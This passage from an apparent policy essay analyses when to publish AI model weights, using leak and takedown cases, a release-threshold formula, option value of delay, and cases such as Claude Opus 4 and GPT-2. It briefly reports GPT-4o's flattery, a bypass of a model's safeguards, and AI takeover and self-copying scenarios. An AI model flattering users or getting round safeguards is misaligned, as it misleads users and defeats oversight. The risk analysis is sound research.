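The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. People also put copies on ordinary hosting sites, including GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta asked such sites to remove the copies, and the head of Hugging Face warned users not to upload the weights. In a notice to GitHub on March 20, Meta (2023) named one page that helped people download the weights. GitHub removed that page and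 the copies other users had made of it, 403 projects in all. Someone posted a draft objection on GitHub, arguing that nobody can hold a copyright in weights trained on public text. The notices still worked on the sites that received them, but they did not stop the spread by BitTorrent, where CyberScoop found LLaMA easily available from several sources.

The takedowns made the weights slightly harder to find and reminded companies that they had no right to build products on them. This effect was brief because in July Meta published a better model, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial uses.

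Meta sent that notice to GitHub more than two weeks after the leak, but even withdrawing a model within hours can be too late. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again. Microsoft had also published it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permanently allows people to copy and share the files, so it had little basis for copyright notices like Meta's.

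In July 2026, more than two years later, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* page showed that one of these copies was still getting about 9,800 downloads a month. The *wizardlm2* page on Ollama, another model library, shows about 308,000 downloads in total. Microsoft withdrew the model over a missed test rather than a known danger, so hosting sites had little reason to refuse the copies. They might do more to block a model that could help people make weapons.

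### How weights differ from tablets, cars and plans

If Microsoft could get 98% of those 308,000 downloads deleted, matching the best figure for Takata, about 6,000 would remain. Almost all of the danger could then return, because any holder can upload the file again. With airbags, the danger falls by roughly 98% when only 2% of cars keep a faulty one, because each car threatens only the people in and around it. The number of faulty cars also falls without any repairs, since owners scrap about 4.5% of cars a year by CARFAX's estimate, while files do not wear out.

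People also have more reason to respond to a product recall than to delete a withdrawn model. A driver with a recalled Takata airbag is in danger and can get a free repair, yet many drivers still don't get one. Someone who has downloaded a model gains nothing by deleting it, and someone who wants it for an attack has a reason to keep it.

However, a model's weights do nothing until someone runs them, whereas a faulty airbag can kill a driver who has never heard of the recall. The larger version of WizardLM-2 has 141 billion parameters, which take up about 280 gigabytes at the usual precision, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. Removing the easy ways to rent or run a model can therefore limit its use even when the file survives.

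Hardware is a weaker barrier for small models. One compressed version of WizardLM-2 in Ollama's library is a 5.4-gigabyte file, small enough for an ordinary laptop. About a week after LLaMA leaked, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that ran its smallest version on a laptop, though many people had assumed that users would need specialised machines. A developer that relies on hardware to keep amateurs from running a model has to consider how small others might make it.

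These cases probably make withdrawal look slightly less effective than it is. If a company quietly removes a dangerous file after twenty people have downloaded it, and none of them shares it, nobody writes about the removal. Even so, the three files in the previous section had been public for between a few hours and a couple of weeks before their owners acted, and in each case people had already made enough copies to keep the file available.

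### Approval before release

The difficulty of recalls is an argument for checking products before people have them. Governments already require this for drugs, and the case for it is stronger when a later recall would achieve less. By that reasoning, open weights need a stricter check than Vioxx did, because Merck could at least stop supplying the drug. The holds on the hydrogen bomb article and the flu papers also support checking early. They kept most of the details from the public for about half a year because they began before publication, while none of the later takedowns kept a file from people who wanted it.

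But the FDA had approved Vioxx. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that regulators or companies eventually withdraw about 4% of new drugs because of serious side effects that pre-approval trials missed. Trials include too few people, for too short a time, to reveal every danger. Drug regulators accept this because they can monitor a drug after it goes on sale and withdraw it if necessary. A developer that publishes a model's weights has little ability to do either. If it copied only the approval stage, it would rely entirely on checks before release, which did not keep Vioxx off the market.

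The cases don't show how strict the check should be. Vioxx also relieved pain for millions of people, and a regulator that had demanded ten years of trials would have kept both Vioxx and many safer drugs from patients who needed them.

### When the feared harm did not follow

People have often been too pessimistic about publication. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the help of Morland's article, and nobody is known to have used the flu papers to cause an outbreak. After the LLaMA leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). No wave of attacks was traced to LLaMA, though it is rarely possible to tell which model wrote a phishing email. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse, but reported no strong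 evidence of any.

The bomb and the virus were hard to make even with instructions. A government building a hydrogen bomb still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, a working atomic bomb to set it off, and many skilled engineers. Repeating the flu experiments took a laboratory and years of practice. LLaMA was instead harmless because it was a weak model by later standards and spammers could already use hosted ones.

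The gun files are a less comforting example, because other people kept improving printed guns after the Liberator. Users had to reload the Liberator by hand after every shot, and criminals had better weapons. But in 2020 a designer published plans for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon that people can make from printed parts and ordinary hardware, and rebels in Myanmar have since used it in combat. The Liberator's harmless early years were therefore a poor guide to how people would eventually use printed guns.

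How reassuring these cases are about AI depends on what an attacker would still need after downloading a model. Someone making a biological weapon would still need materials and laboratory work, although a model that can guide an amateur through that work would remove part of the barrier that made the flu papers safe to publish. A capable model can both write and run the code for an attack on software, so the attacker needs little else except a computer and a target.

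## How the cost of a miss sets the evidence bar

Since tests can't prove that a model is safe, a developer has to decide how low the remaining probability of danger must be before releasing it. That depends on how much harm would come from releasing a dangerous model and how much from withholding a safe one.

Let *p* be the probability, after testing, that the model has a dangerous capability. Let *L* be the loss if the developer releases a dangerous model (a miss), and *B* the benefit that people go without if the developer holds back a safe one (a false alarm). The expected loss from releasing the model is *pL*, and the expected loss from holding it back is (1 − *p*)*B*. Releasing is the better choice when *pL* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*B*. Rearranged, this gives a simple rule:

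Release when *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the limit is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the limit is 0.1, so the developer has to be at least 90% sure that the model is safe.

Doctors have long had a version of this rule for uncertain diagnoses. Pauker and Kassirer proposed that a doctor should treat a patient once the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is what treatment does for a sick patient and the harm is what it does to a healthy one (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018, *The threshold model revisited*). Holding back a model corresponds to treating the patient, which makes the two formulas identical. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) applies the same rule to factories deciding whether a production process is good enough.

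Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the loss. For AI models, "dangerous" should mean that the model has the capability, and the chance that somebody uses it belongs in *L*. If an analyst defines a dangerous model as one that will cause an epidemic, *p* already includes the chance of misuse, and also reducing *L* for that chance would make the release look too safe.

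In the medical version, patients can also decide how heavily to weigh a treatment's side effects. People will disagree about the weights for AI too. A developer earns money from a release and would bear only a small part of the harm from an epidemic, so the limit that suits the developer is probably higher than the limit that suits everyone else.

### What goes into the loss and the benefit

The loss from a miss has two parts. The first is the harm per month multiplied by the exposure window in months. The second is irreversible harm that happens however quickly the window closes, such as an epidemic that starts before anyone notices the misuse. Being able to withdraw a hosted model mainly reduces the first part.

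The benefit, *B*, depends on what the developer would do instead. If the alternative to hosting a model is not releasing it at all, *B* is everything users would get from it. A developer that decides against publishing the weights can usually still host the model, so for open weights *B* is only the extra benefit over hosting. That includes letting a clinic keep patient data on its own computers and letting researchers study the model's internals, but not ordinary coding help, which users would get either way.

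Strictly, *L* for open weights should also exclude the harm that hosting the same model would have caused, but this makes little difference if the open window is much longer than the hosted one.

### A worked example

Suppose a dangerous model would do 10 units of harm a month, none of it from a single early catastrophe, and a false alarm would lose 10 units of benefit. The numbers are invented, and *B* is the same in both cases to isolate the effect of the window.

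If the model is hosted and the exposure window is 2 months, *L* is 20 and the limit is 10/30, or 0.33. If the weights are open and the window is 24 months, *L* is 240 and the limit is 10/250, or 0.04. The developer has to be at least 67% sure that the model is safe before hosting it and at least 96% sure before publishing its weights.

Suppose that, before any testing, the probability that the model is dangerous is 0.3. This is below 0.33, so the hosted release passes without a test, but the open release needs one. Of 1,000 models like this, 300 would be dangerous and 700 safe. Suppose the test clears 90% of the safe ones, or 630. For dangerous models to make up no more than 4% of those cleared, the test can clear at most 26 of them, so it has to catch at least 274 of the 300, or about 91%.

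A developer that plans to host the model should still test it if testing takes few resources, even though the model meets the evidence bar for hosting without a test. Hosting it untested is only slightly better than not releasing it, with an average net benefit of 1 unit (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20). Hosting it only if it passes this test raises the average to about 5.8 units.

The result for open weights depends heavily on the assumed 24 months. With shorter windows, the same calculation gives much looser requirements.

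| Exposure window | Loss from a miss | Highest acceptable *p* | Share of dangerous models the test must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (hosted) | 20 | 0.33 | No test needed |
| 3 months (open) | 30 | 0.25 | 30% |
| 6 months (open) | 60 | 0.14 | 65% |
| 24 months (open) | 240 | 0.04 | 91% |

So two people who disagree only about the length of the window can disagree about whether a fairly weak test is enough. A short window is plausible for an attack on software that users update quickly, but not for a method of growing a virus. The window also closes sooner if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of the costs and benefits of withholding weights, lists the substitutes available to each kind of attacker among the evidence a release committee needs.

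Irreparable harm raises the evidence bar for both kinds of release and narrows the gap between them. If a miss also causes 100 units of irreparable harm, the limit falls from 0.33 to 0.08 for the hosted model and from 0.04 to 0.03 for open weights. The hosted release now needs a test that catches about 83% of dangerous models, and the open release needs one that catches 94%. These figures assume that the irreparable harm is the same in both cases, but it would probably be larger for open weights because more people could try to cause it.

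The limit also depends on how long a false alarm lasts. Suppose that users lose 5 units for each month without the weights. If the developer finds its mistake and publishes after 2 months, *B* is 10, as in the example. If the false alarm lasts 24 months, *B* is 120, and the limit for open weights rises from 0.04 to 0.33, the same as for the hosted model. The bar is therefore higher for open weights only if developers correct false alarms much faster than the rest of the world can close the exposure window. A developer that holds back a model and never tests it again cannot justify using the lower value of *B*.

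### Why a miss costs more as models improve

A missed capability can do more harm in a more capable model. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tried to estimate the increase in harm from biological weapons. He multiplied the number of people who could make a virus by the shares who would try, avoid being stopped and start an epidemic, and then by the likely number of deaths.

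If AI gives attackers no further help, the model estimates about 2,000 expected deaths a year from epidemics started by lone attackers. Righetti then assumes that AI enables another 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that it also helps attackers plan. With no new protective measures, expected deaths rise to 14,000 a year, and to 50,000 if AI can also help find new viruses. Six experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their median estimate for the 14,000-death scenario was 8,000.

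By Righetti's figures, the deaths that AI adds rise fourfold between the last two scenarios, from 12,000 to 48,000 a year. If monthly harm in the worked example also rose fourfold, the limit would fall from 0.33 to 0.11 for hosting and from 0.04 to 0.01 for open weights. The hosted model, which previously passed untested, would need a test that caught about 74% of dangerous models, and the open one would need a test that caught 98%.

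Experts may notice too late that a miss would do more harm than before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity. The median specialist put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025. A developer that had relied on these forecasts would have set its evidence bar too low for several years.

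AI models' hacking ability has also improved quickly. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack, designed by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a much harder simulation, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results show what a missed capability could expose rather than what ordinary users can do. Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the pace of progress changes the calculation of risk for every organisation.

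Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the open model GLM-5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier. If that lag holds, a developer could be deciding in the first half of 2027 whether to publish a model as good at hacking as the Astra models.

Greater ability doesn't automatically lower the limit, because better models are also more useful. If *B* and *L* both double, the limit stays the same. Better defences can also reduce *L*. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median specialist put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% if governments also required closed weights, protection against jailbreaks and screening of DNA orders. The survey combined these measures, so it doesn't show how much closed weights alone would contribute.

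In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Ryan Greenblatt puts a value of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year on the expected deaths from open models that can help amateurs make biological weapons. To offset this, releasing the weights would have to add roughly 0.1% to 1% more to GDP than hosting the same models would, and Greenblatt doubts that ordinary uses are worth that much.

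But Greenblatt thinks open weights also help outside researchers make AI safer and make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and concludes that even a small reduction in that risk probably outweighs the deaths. On this view, publishing a dangerous model at this level of ability does more good than harm, so *L* is negative and no value of *p* would justify withholding the weights. Greenblatt considers the benefit too uncertain to campaign for such releases, and expects open weights to become harmful overall once models can greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help.

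### When the loss is unlimited or the probability unknown

A person who thinks a miss could lead to human extinction might treat *L* as infinite. The limit would then be zero, and a developer could not release any model without being certain that it was safe. This would rule out hosted models too, since a host might fail to stop the first catastrophic use. Treating *L* as infinite also would not clearly favour holding models back. If open weights reduce the chance of an AI takeover, as Greenblatt believes, a false alarm could also lead to an infinite loss, and the formula would give no answer.

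A very large but finite loss at least allows a comparison, though perhaps not a precise one. Righetti's 90% range for the 14,000 expected deaths is 1,200 to 305,000. When *L* is much larger than *B*, the limit is roughly *B*/*L*, so a 250-fold range in the loss produces about a 250-fold range in the limit. The formula can still show which assumption two people disagree about, but it isn't precise enough for a developer to conclude that 0.04 is acceptable and 0.05 is not.

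The probability can be just as hard to establish. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives a version of the rule and uses it to calculate how many test prompts a developer would need. In the worked example, the odds that the model is dangerous start at 3 to 7 and must fall below 1 to 24 for open release, so a pass must reduce them about tenfold. Kaur considers a test that has to distinguish a risky model from one that gives harmful answers half as often. If the risky model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 100, getting no harmful answers to 458 independent prompts reduces the odds tenfold. If its rate is 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 46,000 prompts, and if it is 1 in 100,000, about 460,000.

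Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the feasible maximum, and the largest of the eight test suites in the paper has 2,100. For very rare harms, Kaur wants developers to admit that a clean result on such a test can't establish safety and to say what other evidence they rely on. A developer might show, for example, that it removed dangerous material from the training data. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences for open weights, because users can't reactivate what the model never learned. The defence is still incomplete, because users can supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool.

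Sometimes a developer can estimate *p* only as a range. If the range is 0.01 to 0.2, it is entirely below the example's limit for hosting, so the developer can host the model without knowing more. But the limit for open weights, 0.04, falls inside the range, so a cautious developer would use the top of the range and withhold the weights while it looked for better evidence.

Tse and colleagues similarly recommend sorting models into three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model but should suspend the release of a red-zone model. If a model falls in the yellow zone between them, the developer can release it in stages, give access to vetted researchers, or host it while evaluating whether to publish the weights. Tse and colleagues expect estimates of the remaining risk to be less certain for open weights, because current methods may overstate how well safety training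 survives further training. They want developers to report that uncertainty.

They also warn that small risks can add up over many releases. If 20 developers each publish a model with a *p* of 0.04, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the models is dangerous is about 56%. Each release might be worthwhile on its own, but a government that has to prepare for the consequences needs to know the combined risk.

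### The release of Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether it was dangerous. The company's policy set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. A model needed stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), if it reached the threshold or if Anthropic had not yet shown that it was far enough below it.

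Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which participants, in groups of 8 to 10, each had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, while those who also had the model with its safeguards removed averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the capability, even though every plan contained critical errors.

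Other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% would have suggested that the model was under the threshold, and a score above 80% that it was over. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company's modelling suggested a user might be able to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

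Anthropic hosted the model with ASL-3 protections while continuing to test it. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these included filters for questions about biological weapons, rewards for people who reported ways around them, and a plan to fix those weaknesses within days to weeks. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found the model was below the threshold.

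Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, agreed that Anthropic had good reason to be cautious but thought the tests gave no strong evidence either way. They noted that Anthropic had not published its scoring rules, and that five times the internet group's 25% would be 125%, which may not have been a possible score.

The formula helps explain why weak evidence was enough for this decision. Anthropic was choosing whether to add safeguards, and a false alarm would have meant only some wasted computing power and some wrongly blocked questions. Suppose filters halve the monthly harm from a dangerous hosted model, so that over 2 months they prevent 10 units of harm, in the units of the worked example. If their drawbacks amount to 1 unit, they are worth adding whenever *p* is above 0.1.

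Publishing the weights on the same evidence would have been much harder to justify. Anthropic gave no probability that Claude Opus 4 was over the threshold, but we can substitute Greenblatt's estimate of about 35% for o3, a similarly capable model. With the example's numbers, a *p* of 0.35 is slightly too high for hosting without filters. Filters that halve the harm raise the limit to 0.5, so hosting the model with them is acceptable. The limit for open weights with a 24-month window is still 0.04, because the filters would not apply. To publish the weights, Anthropic would have needed further tests strong enough to reduce the estimated odds that the model was over the threshold about thirteenfold.

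The open release would have passed on the existing evidence only if the exposure window had been shorter than two months. The weights could have given attackers more lasting help than o3, even though OpenAI was already hosting o3 without comparable safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI could still add safeguards to o3 or withdraw it, so attackers might not have had the same help from it for the next two years.

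OpenAI faced a similar decision about open weights that August, when it published gpt-oss. Its researchers wrote in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that they could do little after release, so they had given more weight than in earlier releases to the harm the model would add beyond that of existing technology. They compared it with closed models and with open ones such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. Zhang notes that they concluded the release could add new biological risks. OpenAI still published the weights, but even the versions it had fine-tuned for harm had stayed below its threshold. Anthropic had no comparable result for Claude Opus 4. Even without such training, it had been unable to place the model clearly below its own threshold.

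## What waiting is worth

The rule in the previous section compares publishing a model's weights now with never publishing them. A developer can usually also host the model for a while and decide about the weights later. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, mainly for land, pollution and the climate.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who can develop wild land or preserve it. Nobody knows how much people will value the land in its natural state, but the planner expects to know more later. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

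Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, explain that a planner who replaces the unknown future value of land with its average understates the case for preserving it whenever better information is on the way. A planner who preserves the land can still build on it after learning that few people value it, but one who builds first can't restore it after learning that it was precious. Only the planner who waited can use the new information, so the benefits of building now have to be large enough to make up for losing that chance. This is true even for a planner who doesn't mind risk.

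Publishing weights is like building on the land, and hosting the model is like preserving it.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests a model and estimates a 0.1 chance that it is dangerous. Publishing the weights would cause a loss of 100 if the model is dangerous, or give users a benefit of 20 beyond what they get from the hosted version if it is safe. Hosting the model forever counts as zero. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented.

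Publishing now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 on average. It also passes the previous section's rule, because the 0.1 probability is below the limit of 20/120, or about 0.17.

The developer could instead host the model for three months before deciding whether to publish it, which reduces the benefit to users from 20 units to 17 if the model is safe. If the developer always learns in that time whether the model is dangerous, it publishes a safe model and keeps a dangerous one hosted. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 17 = 15.3 units, almost twice as much as publishing now.

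If the developer learns nothing in the three months, the chance of danger is still 0.1 and publishing is still better than never publishing, so the developer publishes anyway. Waiting is then worth only 0.9 × 17 − 0.1 × 100 = 5.3, which is less than publishing immediately is worth. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise concludes that delay gains nothing if it can't reduce the uncertainty.

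If waiting reveals the truth with probability *q*, it is worth 5.3 + 10*q*. This is more than 8 only if *q* is above 0.27.

| Chance that waiting reveals the truth (*q*) | Value of waiting | Better choice in the example | Highest chance of danger at which publishing now is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | Publish now | 0.17 |
| 0.27 | 8.0 | Equally good | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 10.3 | Wait | 0.06 |
| 1 | 15.3 | Wait | 0.03 |

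The last column shows how much surer a developer should be before publishing if it expects to learn more by waiting. A developer that expects to learn nothing can publish now if it is at least 83% sure that the model is safe, but one that is certain to learn the truth within three months should be about 97% sure.

As long as the developer would publish if it learned nothing, waiting is better when *qpL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*c*, where *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *L* is the loss from releasing it if it is, and *c* is the loss from delaying it if it is safe. In the example, 10*q* must exceed 2.7. Bernanke (1980) gave companies the same advice in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, which was to make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information.

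### What "option value" means

*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) separates two quantities that economists call option value. Quasi-option value, from Arrow and Fisher's work, is the value of learning to someone who waits. It equals the value of waiting with new information minus the value of waiting without it, which is 10*q* in the example.

The other quantity, from Dixit and Pindyck's work on investment, is the value of being able to choose between now and later, minus the value of having to choose between now and never. It measures the gain from being allowed to wait, after subtracting the loss from delay. In the example this is 10*q* − 2.7, or zero if that number is negative.

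The difference matters because quasi-option value can be positive even when waiting is a mistake. If *q* is 0.2, the learning is worth 2, but waiting is worth 7.3 and publishing now is worth 8. A developer can't justify a delay just by showing that it would learn something from waiting.

Information also has no option value unless it could change the decision. After the three months in the example, publishing is the better choice if the chance of danger is below 17/117, or about 0.15, so a test that raised the estimate from 0.10 to 0.12 wouldn't stop the developer from publishing. Similarly, a developer that keeps to a set publication date whatever it finds gets no option value from the delay.

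There is little evidence on how large option value is in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than properly estimating the forests' ordinary benefits. A developer might likewise gain more from estimating the loss better than from calculating option value carefully.

### When learning does not favour caution

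Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that for an irreversible yes-or-no choice, if waiting is best when little information is coming, it is still best when more is coming. This holds whatever the decision-maker's attitude to risk.

When a decision is about how much to do, the prospect of better information can favor holding back either more or less. One of Epstein's examples is a person deciding how much to save before learning what return the savings will earn. Better information later is a reason to save more, so that there is more money to invest when the information arrives. But the person will also invest more wisely, and so can afford to spend more today. In Epstein's model, the prospect of information increases saving only if the person is not very averse to risk.

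Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found a similar condition for a product that may turn out to be toxic. The damage depends on how much people consume over two periods, and scientists learn more about the damage between the two. Expecting better science justifies consuming less now only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much they dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how strongly an uncertain future makes them save.

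In one common model of preferences, this means a standard measure of risk aversion must be below 1. Published estimates of that measure range from 0.1 to 100. In one simulation, Gollier and colleagues set it at 0.5 and compared learning nothing with receiving a signal that would shift the odds of high damage from 50:50 to either 70:30 or 30:70. The prospect of the signal reduced the best level of first-period consumption from 10 to 4, and to below 2 if nobody could remove the toxic stock later. When they set risk aversion at 2 and ignored that constraint, better information increased consumption.

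Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that such conditions are sufficient for the original result but not necessary. They considered the real exceptions special and probably unimportant in practice. Fisher had co-written the 1974 paper, but the disagreement is mathematical, and both sides accept the result for yes-or-no choices.

Whether to publish one model's weights is close to a yes-or-no choice, so the argument for waiting doesn't depend on the developer's attitude to risk. A government that limits how capable open models may be, however, is choosing from a range of possible limits. If the danger also grows with the number of capable models in circulation, the government's problem resembles the one with the toxic product. In that case, the prospect of better tests next year doesn't automatically justify a lower limit this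 year.

### When the precaution is irreversible too

Preserving wild land is easy to reverse, but many precautions are harder to undo. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) considers a society that can emit less now in case the damage is permanent, but may later find that it wasted money on pollution controls. While scientists learn more, the society has a reason to emit less because the damage may be permanent, but also a reason to build fewer controls because they may prove unnecessary.

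Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, summarises an earlier model of Kolstad's. In that model, faster learning means society should pollute less now if it can recover the full cost of the precaution, but the effect is ambiguous if some of that cost is unrecoverable. In Pindyck's own model, society can't recover any of the cost of cutting emissions. Greater uncertainty about future damage then means society should wait for stronger signs of harm before committing to cuts.

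A developer that holds back weights can still publish them next month, so withholding them is easier to reverse than releasing them. But users may never recover some of what they lose in the meantime, for example if a research project loses its funding. In the worked example, if three months of hosting meant a loss of 9 units instead of 3, waiting would be better only if *q* were above about 0.81.

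This is also an argument for temporary precautions over permanent ones. Kolstad's companion paper, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it is more flexible. Similarly, a hold with a review date lets a developer respond to good news as well as bad. A permanent ban on open release gives up the option to publish later, which is part of the value of waiting.

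### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

Outsiders learn a lot about an AI model from weights they can download, so Fisher and Hanemann's assumption that information arrives whichever choice the planner makes isn't quite true here. A developer that waits may have to create the information itself, by giving a few testers the weights or publishing a weaker version first.

OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* treats that release as the standard example of using time as a policy tool. In February 2019 the company announced the model but published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared people would use the largest to mass-produce spam and false news. It published bigger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on November 5.

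OpenAI described what it had learned in updates that August and November. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version published in August and 6.07 for the one published in May. Releasing the full model therefore added little to what people could already download.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for their causes. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but didn't consider it reliable enough to use alone. The company had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and in August two graduate students at Brown University released their own full-size version. OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the versions it had published.

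The information probably did affect the decision. In February OpenAI was unwilling to publish the full model. By November it knew that this model was only slightly more convincing than a public one and that others could build it. These findings mainly reduced the estimated loss from publishing. They were less informative about whether GPT-2 had a dangerous capability. The Middlebury result was a reason for concern, and the lack of known misuse, as with LLaMA, was only weak evidence that the model was safe.

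Publishing smaller versions first reduced the downside of waiting, since researchers had something to work with. It also taught OpenAI more than keeping everything private would have. But this method can miss an ability that appears only in the largest version.

Nine months was also longer than some of this learning required. A survey or a fine-tuning experiment can take weeks, while a developer can watch for misuse and copies for as long as it is willing to wait. A nine-month hold would be harder to justify today, when open models catch up with hosted ones in less time.

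### Can days or weeks teach enough?

A short hold can be worthwhile even if it has only a small chance of revealing the truth, because little is lost by waiting. If waiting three months loses 3 units in the worked example, waiting two weeks loses about 0.5. Waiting two weeks is then better than publishing now if the chance of revealing the truth is above about 0.045. For six weeks, the chance has to be above 0.14. Each further week is worthwhile only if it raises the chance by at least about 0.02.

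Some problems appear within two weeks. GPT-4o's flattery and a way around Fable 5's safeguards came to light within days, and the 2025 espionage campaign within two weeks. A developer that hosts a model for two weeks and monitors its use could reasonably expect to find such faults. It would learn less if only a few trusted partners had access, because they have no reason to misuse the model.

Testing for dangerous capabilities that take skill to bring out requires a longer delay before release. CAISI completed its assessment 22 days after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, so a two-week delay like the one before GLM-5.3 would have been too short. A delay of about a month could have been long enough if CAISI had received the model at the start. The strongest evidence of what further training could do with GLM-5.2 came only when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, about two months after publishing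 GLM-5.2.

A delay of a few weeks can be enough if the developer has arranged the tests in advance, given outsiders proper access and decided which results would stop the release. A two-week delay has almost no option value if nobody runs a new test during it, even if the delay does little harm.

A hold can also help defenders even if the developer learns nothing. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* models a period in which selected defenders have access before the public. They gain a head start only if they have protections in place before attackers get a substitute and before the weights become public. In the model's baseline, sophisticated attackers take about a year on average to find a substitute. Suppose defenders need two months on average, roughly the time it takes to write and install a software patch, and both times vary randomly as the model assumes. The chance that a given defender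 finishes in time is then about 20% with a two-week hold and 71% with a three-month hold.

The benefit to defenders is separate from option value. Option value comes from what the developer learns while waiting, which helps it avoid publishing a dangerous model. Giving defenders time reduces the loss if the developer does publish one, so a three-month hold could be worthwhile even if the developer had already decided to publish.

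### How this differs from the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is another common reason for holding back a risky technology. The best-known weak version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. In strong versions, nobody may begin a risky activity until they have shown that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead.

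The weak form is compatible with the worked example. A developer can be unsure whether a model is dangerous and still have good reason to delay it. But the developer can't use the principle to work out which delays are cost-effective, which is the difficult part. For this reason, Gollier and colleagues called the principle "devoid of practical content", though they thought its main message was clear.

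The strong form of the principle gives a definite answer, but it can conflict with the answer from option value. If a developer has a 0.1 chance of being wrong and expects to learn nothing more, publishing now is the better choice on the example's numbers. Under the strong form, the developer would have to withhold the weights until it could prove the model safe. Since current tests can't prove that, it might have to withhold them forever.

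Option value can also be an argument against taking precautions. People who oppose costly climate policies often want to wait for better science, an approach Gollier and colleagues call "learn then act". Whether the prospect of better information favours caution depends on which mistake is harder to undo, and with open weights that is usually the mistake of publishing them.

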